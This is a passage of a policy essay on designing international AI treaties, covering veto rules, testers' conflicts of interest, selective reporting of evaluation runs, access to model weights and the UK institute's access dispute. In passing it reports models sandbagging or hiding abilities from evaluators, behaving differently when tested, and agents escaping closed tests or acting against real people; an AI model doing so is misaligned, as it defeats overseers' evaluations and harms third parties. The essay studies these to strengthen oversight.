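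If a treaty on AI followed this arrangement, the testing body would determine what a model can do, and the council of states would have to accept its findings when deciding whether to put the model under the treaty. This division is attractive, but letting states consider economic factors in the vote would be risky, because the leading AI companies are central to the American economy, whereas a drug that most states want to control rarely provides a large share of any government's tax revenue.

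### The veto

The voting rules of these institutions give very different amounts of power to a single objector. The figures assume that every member votes.

| Who decides | Members | Votes needed to act | States needed to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's Executive Council, at the start | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Council in the *If Anyone Builds It* draft | 15 | 8 | 8 |
| IAEA Board, on a breach | 35 | 18 | 18 |
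| Test-ban council, on an inspection | 51 | 30 | 22 |
| Commission on Narcotic Drugs, on a drug | 53 | 36 | 18 |

In MIRI's draft, a veto can allow a project to continue as well as stop one. If the technical body pauses an American project because of the model's capabilities, the United States can veto the pause. It can also veto a decision by the Director-General to lower the compute limit. This defeats the purpose of an independent tester, because a state can exempt its own model from control.

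Scher and colleagues have a reasonable defence of the veto. They don't expect powerful states to join an agreement that goes against their security or economic interests, and they argue that the agreement can adapt faster if few parties have to approve a change. Washington would be unlikely to let eight other states decide the fate of its leading AI company, and a majority rule that keeps both powers out of the treaty would be worse than a veto.

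A treaty could avoid both problems by letting the technical staff's ruling stand unless the council agrees by consensus to overturn it. The World Trade Organization adopts the rulings of its dispute panels this way, so a losing state can block a ruling only if everyone else, including the winner, agrees. This worked well for two decades. Then the United States, unhappy with the appeals court, refused to approve new judges, and in December 2019 the court was left with too few members to hear cases. An AI treaty would also need to protect the testing body's appointments and budget, or a state that had lost its veto over rulings could still disable the body.

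The 1971 convention has a milder opt-out. In exceptional circumstances, a state that objects to a new listing can notify the UN within 180 days that it won't apply all the controls. It must still apply a minimum set, and the listing remains in force for everyone else. Under a similar rule for AI, a model's home state might reject the heavier duties but still have to keep the weights secure and report incidents. Other governments could apply the full rules to the model in their own markets. This is a second-best solution, because a state that exempted its own laboratory could still do serious harm, but the finding that the model falls under the treaty would stand.

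### Speed

An AI testing body that needed both Chinese and American consent would probably take longer to create than one founded by like-minded states. IPS Journal points out that governments set up the International Energy Agency swiftly after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and the Financial Action Task Force in 1989. Both began among states with similar interests. The IAEA, which had to include the Soviet Union as well as the United States, took about three and a half years from President Eisenhower's proposal to its founding in 1957.

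Middle powers could start without the great powers. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by LaForge and Orr for countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members to share testing facilities and make access to their combined markets depend on safety tests. LaForge and Orr want a common agenda in time for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. A shared laboratory could develop tests and train staff before a global treaty existed. The countries could deny market access to a company that withheld its model, but they couldn't make a company submit a model kept for its own use.

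The testing body would have only weeks to rule on a model like Astra. The drug convention's process would be far too slow, because the WHO's expert committee usually meets once a year and a new listing takes full effect 180 days after states receive notice. The IAEA can be slower still. An opposition group revealed secret Iranian nuclear sites in August 2002, and the Director General reported breaches in November 2003, but the Board did not formally find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005.

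Diplomacy caused most of that last delay. By contrast, the test-ban data centre's first automatic estimates reached states within about two hours of a North Korean explosion, since no state had to approve them. An AI body could act faster by letting its technical staff issue a provisional ruling as soon as the tests end, which the council would then review. MIRI's thirty-day power to change the compute limit would be a good starting point, though thirty days is already long for a model awaiting release.

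### The limits of the nuclear comparison

Nuclear treaties are the usual model for these proposals, but some of their advantages don't carry over to AI. The IAEA rarely has to argue about whether a substance is plutonium, and for decades it has used 8 kilograms of plutonium as the approximate amount from which a state could make a bomb. An AI body would have to decide which abilities are dangerous and reconsider as defences improved. Its standards would be easier to dispute than physical facts, so it would need to explain its verdicts more fully.

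A speaker in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, a talk about a treaty proposal hosted by FAR.AI, argues that nuclear weapons give a state an advantage over its opponents, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owner too. If governments believed this, they would have less reason to cheat on an AI treaty than on a nuclear one. However, the argument applies only to AI that escapes control. A model that is just very good at hacking gives its owner the same kind of advantage as nuclear weapons, and most models near a treaty's first threshold would probably be of this sort. The speaker concedes that the perceived gains from AI, and the market for it, could be very large.

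The nuclear record is more useful for deciding who should set the standard of proof. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* argues that neither number came from seismology. Each reflected how much uncertainty its government would accept, and more inspections would have given a country more chances to spy as well as more assurance. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. An AI testing body would face a similar choice in deciding how many dangerous models it could accept missing. Its engineers could calculate the error rates but couldn't determine which rate was acceptable. Governments should agree on the acceptable rate before the first disputed model, while none of them knows whose company it will hurt.

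Regroup Playbook argues that aviation is a better guide than nuclear weapons. States restricted nuclear technology from the beginning, while AI is already part of daily life, and aviation's rules have stayed flexible enough to cover both propeller planes and jets that land themselves. But the International Civil Aviation Organization leaves the certification of aircraft to national regulators, so a treaty that copied it would set international rules without creating an international body to test AI models.

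## Conflicts of interest among testers

A tester can err by leaving a dangerous model outside the treaty or by bringing a harmless one under it. Every potential tester has a reason to prefer one of these errors, and usually a weaker reason to prefer the other.

| Tester | What it stands to gain | Error it favours | What pulls the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Freedom from the treaty's duties | Leaving its own model uncovered | High scores impress customers and investors |
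| Auditor paid by the developer | Repeat business | Leaving the client's model uncovered | A name for accuracy, if regulators check its work |
| Home state's institute | A stronger national industry | Leaving domestic models uncovered | Its own security agencies may fear the model |
| Rival state's institute | A slower competitor, and knowledge of its model | Covering the competitor's models | Fear of the same treatment on the return visit |
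| International body | Money and cooperation from its members | Leaving the strongest members' models uncovered | More covered models justify a larger budget |

A rival would benefit from testing a model even if the model turned out to be harmless, because the rival's staff would have spent days learning how it behaves. If covered models also face regular inspections, finding that the model is covered would lead to further visits. A rival might therefore ask for more tests even when the result is already clear.

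An international body has no AI company to protect, but it depends on its largest contributors. In 2002 the United States, the biggest funder of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, accused the organisation's Director-General, José Bustani, of mismanagement and called for his removal. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty. The members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions, and an international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. Whichever explanation is right, his successors knew that the largest funder could get them removed. An AI body that relied on the United States and China for money and access to models would probably test American and Chinese models less strictly than a French one.

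### Selective reporting

Because scores vary from run to run, a tester with a stake in the outcome can run a test several times and report the result it prefers, without falsifying anything.

Suppose a treaty covers models that score 50 or more, and one model's true score, its average over a very large number of runs, is 52. Single runs scatter around 52 in a bell curve with a standard error of 4 points. The chance that one run falls below the threshold is

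Φ((50 − 52) / 4) = Φ(−0.5) ≈ 0.31

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. A developer that honestly runs the test once therefore has a 31% chance of wrongly escaping the treaty. If it runs the test five times and reports only the lowest score, it escapes unless all five runs land above 50:

1 − (1 − 0.31)⁵ ≈ 0.84

A rival can do the same in the other direction. If the model's true score is 48, a single run has a 31% chance of reading above 50, and five runs have an 84% chance of producing at least one such reading. Either tester could hand over a complete, genuine transcript of the run it reported.

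More testing reduces the error if the verdict uses every run, and increases it if the tester chooses. For a model two points from the threshold, the chances of a wrong verdict are:

| Number of runs | Tester reports the average of all runs | Tester reports the run that suits it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% |
| 5 | 13% | 84% |
| 20 | 1% | over 99.9% |

Reporting only the lowest of several runs helps a developer much less when the model's true score is well above the threshold of 50. If the true score is 60, only about 3% of sets of five runs would include a score below 50.

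The remedy is to register every run in advance. The tester would give a registrar, such as another member's institute, the hash of the model's weights, the harness, the tasks and the number of runs. The verdict would use the average of all registered runs. A missing run would count against the tester, as a score above the threshold if the tester is the developer and below it if the tester is a rival. A fault in the test, like the exposed passwords in OpenAI's Cyber Range, could justify repeating the runs, but both sets would stay on record. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that governments require developers to register some internal safety evaluations in advance, partly so that officials know which ones exist.

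Averaging makes sense only for repeated runs of the same set-up, since a weak prompt would drag the average down. Testers could try several prompts and harnesses, pick the set-up with the highest score, and then run it again a registered number of times. Only the new runs would count, because the first high score was probably partly due to luck.

Registration is easier to enforce against a visiting rival than against a developer. Visitors work on the host's computers, so the host can count their runs. A developer can practise in private until it finds a set-up in which the model scores 49, then register that set-up. It could also train the model to underperform, and Thurnherr and colleagues cite research showing that a developer can make a model hit a chosen score. So someone other than the developer has to run at least some of the tests, and that tester needs to be paid.

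### Who pays the auditor

The best evidence on paying auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

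As safeguards, the system's rules limited an audit firm to three years in a row with the same plant and let the regulator strike off firms that filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000 to carry out. Many auditors evidently skipped some measurements.

Duflo and colleagues took 473 plants and randomly moved about half of them to a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

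- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

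Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. For particulate matter, a form of air pollution, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit and that 73% were between 75% and 100% of it. When the engineers measured the same plants, 59% exceeded the limit and 19% fell in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors wrongly reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

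The new system cut these false passes by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one, so the change didn't come from hiring better auditors. Some cheating continued, as auditors in the new system still put 39% of particulate readings in the narrow band, compared with 14% when engineers checked.

The plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. Treaty drafters should expect AI developers to behave the same way, responding to accurate tests only if the results have consequences.

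Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this change had an effect of its own. They also warn that over time the engineers might start colluding with the auditors. Gujarat nevertheless wrote random assignment and repeat checks into its rules in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. Software now assigns the auditors, so even officials can't choose who audits a plant, and plants pay a fixed price, as J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* explains.

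AI evaluation today shares some features with Gujarat's old audit system. Developers choose which outsiders test their models. Hatheway (2026) reports in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that METR, the nonprofit that tested GPT-5.6 Sol, receives computing credits from the laboratories it works with. METR has published findings that were awkward for those laboratories, so there is no sign that it behaves like Gujarat's worst auditors. But the laboratories have had little reason to pressure METR, since a bad result has so far brought them some bad publicity but no legal restrictions. A treaty would give them more reason, because a bad result could then limit what they may legally do.

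### The 737 MAX

Aircraft certification shows how a manufacturer's conflict of interest can spread to its regulator and then damage that regulator's standing abroad. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

The FAA lets some Boeing employees do certification work on the FAA's behalf. According to Fortune (2020), investigators for the Democratic majority on a congressional committee concluded that this system had "inherent conflicts of interest" and that Boeing had too much influence over senior FAA managers. In some cases, FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (Axios, 2020).

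Boeing's handling of one test resembles selective reporting. The 737 Max had flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without the pilot's command. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to this, and called the situation "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* includes the result among those that Boeing withheld from the FAA. According to Business Jet Traveler, the investigators accepted that Boeing had no duty to share it but argued that the law should create one. In 2016, a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA had also raised concerns inside the company but did not pass them on to the agency.

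The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) notes that both Boeing and the FAA suggested the certification had complied with the rules. That is a warning for any treaty whose auditors check only whether a developer followed its procedure. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could develop similar divided loyalties if the companies paid them.

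Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, other countries usually followed the regulator in the manufacturer's home country when they grounded an aircraft or let it fly again (CAPA, *Aviation safety regulators may diverge over Boeing 737 MAX's return*). But in March 2019, China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, two days before the United States did (Oman Observer, *China's 737 move shows growing global aviation clout*, 2019). The EU and others followed China while the US regulator, the FAA, repeated that it saw no safety problem (Fortune, 2019).

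The distrust continued that October, when the EU's regulator chose to run its own tests before allowing the 737 MAX back into service (Reeves, 2019, *Further MAX delay likely as EU agency plans tests of jet*). Reuters' *FAA's global dominance fades* describes foreign regulators checking the FAA's work and setting their own conditions as the 20-month American grounding neared its end.

China had its own interests in grounding the aircraft. It was developing a competing airliner, the C919, and industry sources told the journalist Goh that it had struggled to win the FAA approval that would help sell the C919 to Western airlines. The Oman Observer suggested that the grounding might also give Beijing leverage in trade talks. But the aircraft was unsafe, and a rule that dismissed China's verdict because of its motives would have kept it flying. When a tester has a conflict of interest, others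 should check its evidence rather than ignore it.

Foreign regulators also had two crashes as evidence. If testers wrongly find that a model falls outside a treaty, there may be no such warning before someone uses it in a serious attack.

### A testing institute that also promotes an industry

CAISI, the American testing institute, has a conflict of interest in its mandate. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" in AI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) says CAISI will lead unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It will also assess the capabilities of American and "adversary" systems, look for backdoors in the adversary systems, and study international competition. CAISI is also the industry's main point of contact in government.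 Abroad, it represents American interests by guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and it helps ensure American dominance of international AI standards.

Under a treaty, the same institute might have to rule that an American model falls under international restrictions. Its staff could do so honestly, and the mandate requires commercial systems to remain secure by national security standards, but a foreign government could still cite the mandate as evidence of bias in every dispute. Carvao (2025) found Lutnick's language "somewhat contradictory" because he promised both to apply national security standards and to free innovators from them. According to Capacity's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*, Wired had reported earlier that year that staff were encouraged to work on "America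 First" efforts, including tools to expand the country's global position in AI.

CAISI also depends on the companies it tests, because it works through voluntary agreements. A company that disliked its findings could presumably stop cooperating. By May 2026 the agreements covered Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Hatheway argues that CAISI's security tests may be rigorous but are not independent of the industry.

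One answer is to separate testing AI models from promoting the industry. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and licensed nuclear power until Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave licensing to a new regulator. However, Congress also removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation in 1996, and two decades later the agency still deferred to Boeing. Limiting CAISI to testing would remove an easy objection to its rulings, but it would still be exposed to political pressure and rely on developers to grant access voluntarily.

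### Which remedies work against which testers

Random assignment stops a developer from choosing a lenient auditor. It works best with many qualified auditors, and AI has few, so a developer would soon be assigned the same ones again. Auditors also need time to learn a new model and its harness, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors must invest heavily in knowing a client. A treaty with many members could also choose national institutes at random, excluding those of the developer's home state and that state's main rival. In a treaty between only two rivals, this would leave no institutes to choose from.

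When fees are pooled, an auditor no longer depends on a particular client for its income. The fee has to cover the cost of an honest test, including the computing, or auditors will cut corners as they did in Gujarat. Evaluators also depend on developers for access to models. Thurnherr and colleagues propose that public bodies negotiate access on evaluators' behalf, which would reduce that dependence. Pooling changes little for an international body, since its members already share the costs and the largest can threaten to withhold its share. A levy on developers at a rate fixed in the treaty would give the body some independence from both developers and member states.

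Retests are useful against every kind of tester, because they can expose a wrong score without anyone having to prove a motive. Gujarat's 20% rate was enough partly because auditors filed many readings. If a firm files ten false readings, the chance that engineers repeat at least one is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

If a treaty retested only a sample of models near the threshold, a developer that declares two a year could face only a 36% chance of a retest, so the treaty should retest all of them. The second tester should also have a different motive from the first. If a developer and a rival both find that a model is below the threshold, their agreement is more convincing than agreement between two teams that want the same answer.

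Liability for false declarations is the weakest remedy on its own. Gujarat could already strike off dishonest auditors, but this made little difference until somebody repeated the measurements. Liability also covers only what the law requires people to declare, and Boeing had no duty to report its slow simulator test. A treaty could require developers to declare every registered run, so that leaving one out would be a false declaration. Liability would still do little to restrain a rival government, which is unlikely to pay a fine to its competitor. It would also do little to restrain the staff of an international body, who usually have legal immunity for their official work. The treaty could instead suspend a rival's right to visit if retests repeatedly contradicted its scores, and let the international body's members see every transcript behind a ruling.

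## Access to model weights

A retest can catch a wrong verdict only if the second tester has enough access to the model to bring out its full ability. The developer decides how much access to give, from an ordinary customer account to a copy of the weights. More access makes a "not covered" verdict more believable, but it also exposes more of the model if something goes wrong.

### Five levels of access

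A tester using the public interface sends requests like any customer and meets the same refusals. When OpenAI tried to trick its models into giving forbidden help with hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol. A tester might therefore rate the more dangerous model as the less capable one. OpenAI also refuses a broader range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk, and a foreign institute that keeps asking for exploits could easily look high-risk. If the model shows a dangerous ability anyway, the tester can rule that the treaty covers it, but a low score is very weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. This access poses little risk to the developer or its home state, since they already accept the same exposure to every customer.

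The developer can also switch off the safeguards for the tester and still keep the weights on its own servers. A low score then can't result from a refusal, although it may still reflect poor prompts or too few attempts. But the tester can't see which weights are running, so a dishonest developer could substitute a weaker model. This access is also riskier for the developer and its home state, because it gives a working hacking tool to a foreign team and to anyone who steals the team's login. Accidents are another risk. In 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. But according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, Anthropic has reviewed four incidents in which its models reached the open internet during supposedly closed tests, so refusing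 foreign testers would probably not remove this risk.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. A developer can offer it through an interface, where the tester submits the examples and the developer's servers adjust a private copy. This is probably the best way to uncover abilities that a model is hiding. In an "auditing game" whose results AISI published in December 2025, one team built models, some of which hid their abilities, and a second team could not reliably tell which ones did. Further training consistently brought the hidden abilities out. A low score after serious fine-tuning is therefore much better evidence that a model lacks an ability than a low score without it. A high score becomes harder to interpret, because the tester may have taught the model the ability instead of revealing it. The treaty would have to limit how much training counts, perhaps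 to what a well-funded thief could do with stolen weights. The developer's main risk is that its servers then hold a copy with the safeguards trained away.

Testers who use the weights on site can examine the calculations inside the model and choose how to train it further for the test. They can also check the file against its hash, so they can be fairly sure which model they tested. But the length of the visit limits their evidence, and they can't repeat the test with better software unless the host invites them back. The home state risks more, since foreign specialists could learn how the company builds its models without taking any files.

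A tester that holds a copy of the weights can go on testing for months, improve its harness and keep its tasks secret from the developer. But it still can't prove that nobody will ever find a dangerous ability in the model, or that the developer uses the same file in its products. The developer's home state also couldn't undo the transfer if the tester's government used the model or lost it to thieves. A treaty that required rival states to hand over weights would spread the models it was meant to control.

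A high score is valid evidence however much access the tester had, but a low score is less reliable when the tester had less access. A treaty could therefore require the least intrusive test first, and closer access only if the model scored below the threshold. A developer that wanted to protect its secrets could stop the process at any point by accepting that the treaty covers its model.

### Why weak tests miss dangerous models

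AISI's newest cyberattack test shows how easily a tester could wrongly conclude that the treaty doesn't cover a model. The test, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network that AISI built with help from the American security company SpecterOps. A model starts on an outside machine with no passwords for the network and has to take control of the research department's Windows systems. With safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

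GPT-6 Astra needed a lot of time, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429 for each success. Suppose a tester had stopped every run after 24 hours. The success rate it recorded would have been

S(b) = s × F(b)

where b is the time limit, s is the share of runs that would succeed with no limit, and F(b) is the share of those successes that take no longer than b. For GPT-6 Astra, s was 1 and F reached one half only at 42.6 hours, so at 24 hours the recorded rate could not have exceeded one half. A treaty that covered models with a success rate above one half would have missed a model that never failed. The median for GPT-6.2 Astra was 15.4 hours, so the same limit could also have made the gap between the two models look much wider than it is.

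Working with Irregular in early 2026, AISI found that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do in cyber tests. (A token budget limits how much text a model can read and write, and so how much work it can do.) AISI later showed that raising these limits changes how capable a model appears, how difficult the tasks it can solve are, and how fast the best models seem to be improving. A treaty body that kept the same budget every year would therefore misjudge both what a model can do and how fast models are improving.

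A tester could keep doubling the budget until the score stopped rising. If the score was still rising when the money ran out, the tester would have found only a lower limit on the model's ability, and shouldn't rule that the treaty doesn't cover it. AISI calls its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and it thinks better software or a human guide could improve them. Models may also perform differently when they detect that they are being tested.

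Tests can also overstate a model's ability. In Zero Energy, a misconfigured router let the model disguise its connections as coming from inside the network, which gave it a better start than AISI had intended. The network also had no human defenders, and one of Windows' stronger protections was off. If a treaty covered models that can break into well-defended companies, OpenAI could fairly object that Zero Energy doesn't prove its model can do so. But while a developer has good reason to point out flaws that raise its model's score, it has little reason to report those that lower it.

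### The dispute over British access

Britain has no major AI developer of its own, so AISI tests foreign companies' models under voluntary agreements. These worked well until the summer of 2026. In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and share access to them. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes how developers also gave AISI "deep system access" in 2025. In April 2026 AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. That June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been given access to Mythos and Fable before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

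In June, the US government showed how quickly it could cut off foreigners' access to AI models. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the export controls on Fable and Mythos applied to every foreign national, including those employed by Anthropic, and the company suspended access for all its customers to avoid difficulties in complying.

On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without giving it to AISI first. The Financial Times reported that comparable American organisations had access, and that no developer had previously withheld a major model from AISI before launch. According to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, Anthropic wrote that only a set of US organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to widen access to foreign partners. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete,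 told a parliamentary committee the same thing in a letter quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, and added that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. That month, after months of talks, the EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Anthropic's older model, Mythos 5.

In late September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reported that, according to a senior American official, Washington wanted to secure American systems first and applied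 this policy to every new frontier model. This appears to conflict with AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra, unless the American review had already finished.

The request may well explain why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states that it does, but Anthropic declined to comment on Politico's report, and the date of the request does not seem to be public. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, British ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely.

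The Trump administration then changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He credited several weeks of talks with the US government and the developers, including some at a gathering King Charles hosted in Scotland, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. Narayan did not list all the models, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was among them. OpenAI later confirmed that AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its November release, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

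The episode drew two serious criticisms of Britain's approach. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute relying on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth", and that governments should make testing mandatory. A British law could require tests of models sold in Britain, but Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 there. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expected more refusals, because the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset and could see foreign institutes as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. The reversal a month later is only weak evidence against his prediction. When Bloomberg asked how long the access would last, Narayan said Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit.

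A home state can therefore block a foreign tester without passing a law. A request to two companies seems to have been enough to stop even a close ally, whose institute had published a joint evaluation with the American one in July. China would have much less chance of changing Washington's mind. Delay can do as much damage as refusal, because a late verdict can't prevent anything users have already done with the model. Almost six weeks passed between the release of Mythos 5.1 and Narayan's announcement.

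Still, Washington's stated aim of protecting its own systems first was reasonable. A treaty could give the home state access first for a fixed time, perhaps the 30 days in the American order, and then require it to give the foreign tester access. Researchers at the University of Surrey advise Britain to negotiate access guarantees between governments. However, the 2024 agreement between the two institutes already provided for shared access, so there must be some consequence for breaking a guarantee. If the treaty presumed that any model withheld from its testers was covered, a home state would gain much less by refusing.

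### Testing without handing over the weights

Home states would also have less reason to refuse a test if it revealed less. The developer would first register a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short code that identifies the file. With SHA-256, a common method, the chance that a different file has the same code by accident is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. Software companies use such codes every day, so this step could be taken now. Developers often serve customers a compressed version of a model, which has a different hash, so they would have to register every version.

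Scher and Thiergart suggest running the model in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a chip that neither side can tamper with, which runs only code both sides have approved and keeps the data hidden. The developer loads the encrypted weights and the tester loads its tasks. The chip then uses a secret key stored inside it to sign a statement of what it ran, and the tester compares the statement with the registered hash. The United States could in principle run its unpublished cyber benchmark on a Chinese model this way without revealing the questions.

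Nvidia already offers a version of this feature, which might be good enough between allies but probably isn't yet between rivals. Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that existing chips could withstand a well-resourced state, which might extract the key and forge the statement. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that had not been peer reviewed, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) found that some security features of this kind were already common. They also found unsolved technical problems and the risk of untrusted suppliers, which would worry a Chinese inspector relying on an American chip.

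The low-tech alternative is a jointly watched room with ordinary computers and no outside connection, much like the one a rival's visiting team would use. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often make up for missing technology. The two states could buy ten identical machines, pick one at random for the test and let the visitors take the others apart. If the host had secretly altered one machine, there would be only a 10% chance that the test used it. States could set up such a room without any new invention, but Baker and colleagues list small computer clusters that both sides can physically secure among the things that still need to be built. Testing there would also be slow, since ten runs as long as GPT-6 Astra's median on Zero Energy, done one after another, would take almost 18 days.

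Only agreed outputs, such as the score and the hash, would leave the room or the chip, and a limit on their size would protect the weights. If the weights fill one terabyte and each test may export one megabyte, a thief who hid pieces of the weights in the outputs would need a million tests to get them all. A size limit wouldn't stop smaller leaks, such as a working exploit. But testers need to read the transcripts to catch mistakes, as the institutes discovered when they compared their scores on GSM8K. Both sides should therefore read the transcripts inside, leave a sealed copy there for later disputes and export only its hash. Governments could adopt these rules today. In a more ambitious version, an AI system that both sides trusted would do the evaluation and report only the result, but Scher and Thiergart think that would require favourable developments in AI.

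Finally, somebody has to check that the developer deploys the model it submitted. The developer could keep a log of the model's answers to customers, and inspectors could pick some at random and run the same requests through the registered weights. If another model produced a share f of the answers, the chance that a sample of n answers includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

When f is 1% and n is 300, this is about 95%. But the same model can answer the same request slightly differently each time, so inspectors would have to tell this variation from the differences caused by a swapped model.

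A developer could also run a stronger model on other computers and leave it out of the log. To find it, inspectors would have to account for all the chips, using devices that intercept the data passing between chips or measure their power use. Baker and colleagues think this could eventually work, but engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies. Whistleblower programmes could start much sooner, though their success would depend on how many people knew about the violation and how loyal they were. In October Narayan suggested that Britain could use its experience in semiconductor design to develop verification skills, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

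Checking deployment is the least developed step and would work best against large commercial use. Baker and colleagues designed their methods to detect thousands of chips used for several months. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, so a company or ministry could attack a network with a secret model while using far less computing than these methods are meant to detect.

### Models that anyone can download

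Any state can test a model whose developer publishes the weights, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's. Testers can confirm that they all have the same file, remove the model's refusals and fine-tune it as much as they like. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model, and AISI reported that the model trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability. If two institutes disagree about an open-weight model, a third can repeat both tests.

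However, a ruling made after the weights are published comes too late, because nobody can recall them and a duty to guard them or delay their release no longer has any effect. Safeguards also offer little protection, because users can easily bypass them when no company controls access, as The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes. In July AISI found that recent open-weight models performed similarly in cyber tests to closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models with cyber abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. If a treaty restricted only closed models, open models with the same abilities could be freely available within months.

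Developers should have to submit a model for testing before they publish its weights, and testers should fine-tune it, because users will. In October 2026 AISI published a study of open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked, but its effect might not survive fine-tuning. An open-weight model could score below a treaty's biological threshold at release and exceed it after someone trains it on the missing data, so the decision on whether the treaty covers the model should be based on its score after such training.

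## Staff, money and time for testing

Fine-tuning a model before the test, raising the budget until the score stops rising and repeating doubtful runs would all make a verdict more reliable. They also take skilled people, computing power and weeks of work, and most governments could supply very little of these.

### What the institutes have

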